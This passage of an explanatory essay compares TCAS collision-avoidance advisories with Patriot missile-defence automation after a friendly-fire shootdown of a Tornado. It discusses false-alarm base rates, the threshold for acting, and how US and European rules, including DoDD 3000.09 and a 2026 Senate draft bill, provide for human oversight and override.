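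The conditions made false alarms likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while there were only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. If IFF failed on 1% of sorties, and 1% of the aircraft with failed IFF flew like a missile, about four friendly aircraft would look hostile. Alongside the nine real missiles, they would make up about 31% of the hostile-looking tracks. If tighter criteria meant that only 0.1% of the aircraft with failed IFF resembled a missile, that share would fall to about 4%.

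These percentages are invented, but the real outcome was in the same range. The public summary records that Patriot batteries engaged 11 tracks, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at the batteries, every track labelled as one was a false alarm, however well the software usually performed.

The Board recommended that operators have more oversight and control of major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft and better sharing of tracks. The UK recommendations included an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

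More control alone would probably not have been enough. The crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the decision to launch, and a second approval based on the same screen might only have used up more of the minute they had. Information that contradicted the label, such as a list of friendly aircraft due back at the base, would have given them a reason to hold fire.

### Why investigators drew opposite lessons

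The cost of a false action explains much of the difference. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *M* the harm of failing to act on a real one and *F* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is better when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

An unnecessary climb disturbs the traffic and the passengers, but failing to avoid a collision can kill everyone on board. If a collision is 10,000 times worse, pilots should follow the advisory even when the chance of one is only 0.01%. In air defence, if shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile hit the battery, the crew should fire only when the threat is more likely than not to be real. Pilots could therefore be right to follow an advisory even when a missile crew with equally good tracking would be right to doubt one.

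Another difference is that pilots can reverse a TCAS manoeuvre, but nobody can reverse a missile hit. When the danger has passed, TCAS announces "clear of conflict" and the pilots return to their assigned altitude.

A missing signal has different effects in collision avoidance and air defence. If a transponder fails, TCAS does not detect the aircraft and gives no warning or advice about it. When the Tornado's IFF failed, the lack of a reply counted as evidence that the aircraft was hostile, which led to a wrongful attack.

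Delay also has different consequences in the two cases. At the standard climb or descent rate, an aircraft loses 25 feet of separation for each second its pilots delay in following TCAS, and they are unlikely to learn much by waiting. For the Patriot crew, waiting a few more seconds would probably have corrected the classification, but this is clear only in hindsight. The same delay could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

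ICAO narrowed pilots' discretion only for one kind of advisory, which lasts less than a minute. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic protocol. Both positions fit Inagaki's argument that authority should depend on the situation, although a battery facing missiles and friendly aircraft at once would need different rules for different tracks.

### What the rules require now

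Aviation rules require equipment that pilots can override. Under US certification standards for large airliners, cockpit systems must behave predictably and unambiguously, and must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Each pilot must be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly from the control wheel or its equivalent. The autopilot must not create an unsafe condition if a pilot forces the controls against it. European standards are very similar. Manufacturers must therefore make it easy to override an autopilot that is flying a TCAS manoeuvre, although under the operating rules pilots should not do so without a strong reason.

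The main US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which covers their design, testing and use. Its best-known requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the directive also requires commanders and operators to use such weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

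Human judgement in this sense covers more than override. The directive's definitions include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and weapons that select their own targets while an operator can stop them. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch such a system on, without approving each attack. The policy therefore permits a missile defence system that fires by itself under supervision.

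The requirements described here are those of the January 2023 text, which may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum's stated aim was to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego published a letter warning that a rushed revision could shorten testing and weaken operators' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the deadline fell in early September.

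The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would put more specific requirements into law. These systems would have to allow human supervision, offer a way to intervene or stop an attack, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, but that the Pentagon had asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office responsible for testing these systems.

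The Tornado case suggests that providing adequate data would be the hardest of these requirements to meet. The Patriot crew were supervising the system, could have withheld fire, and ordered the launch themselves, but they lacked adequate data, which a designer cannot supply by adding a stop button.
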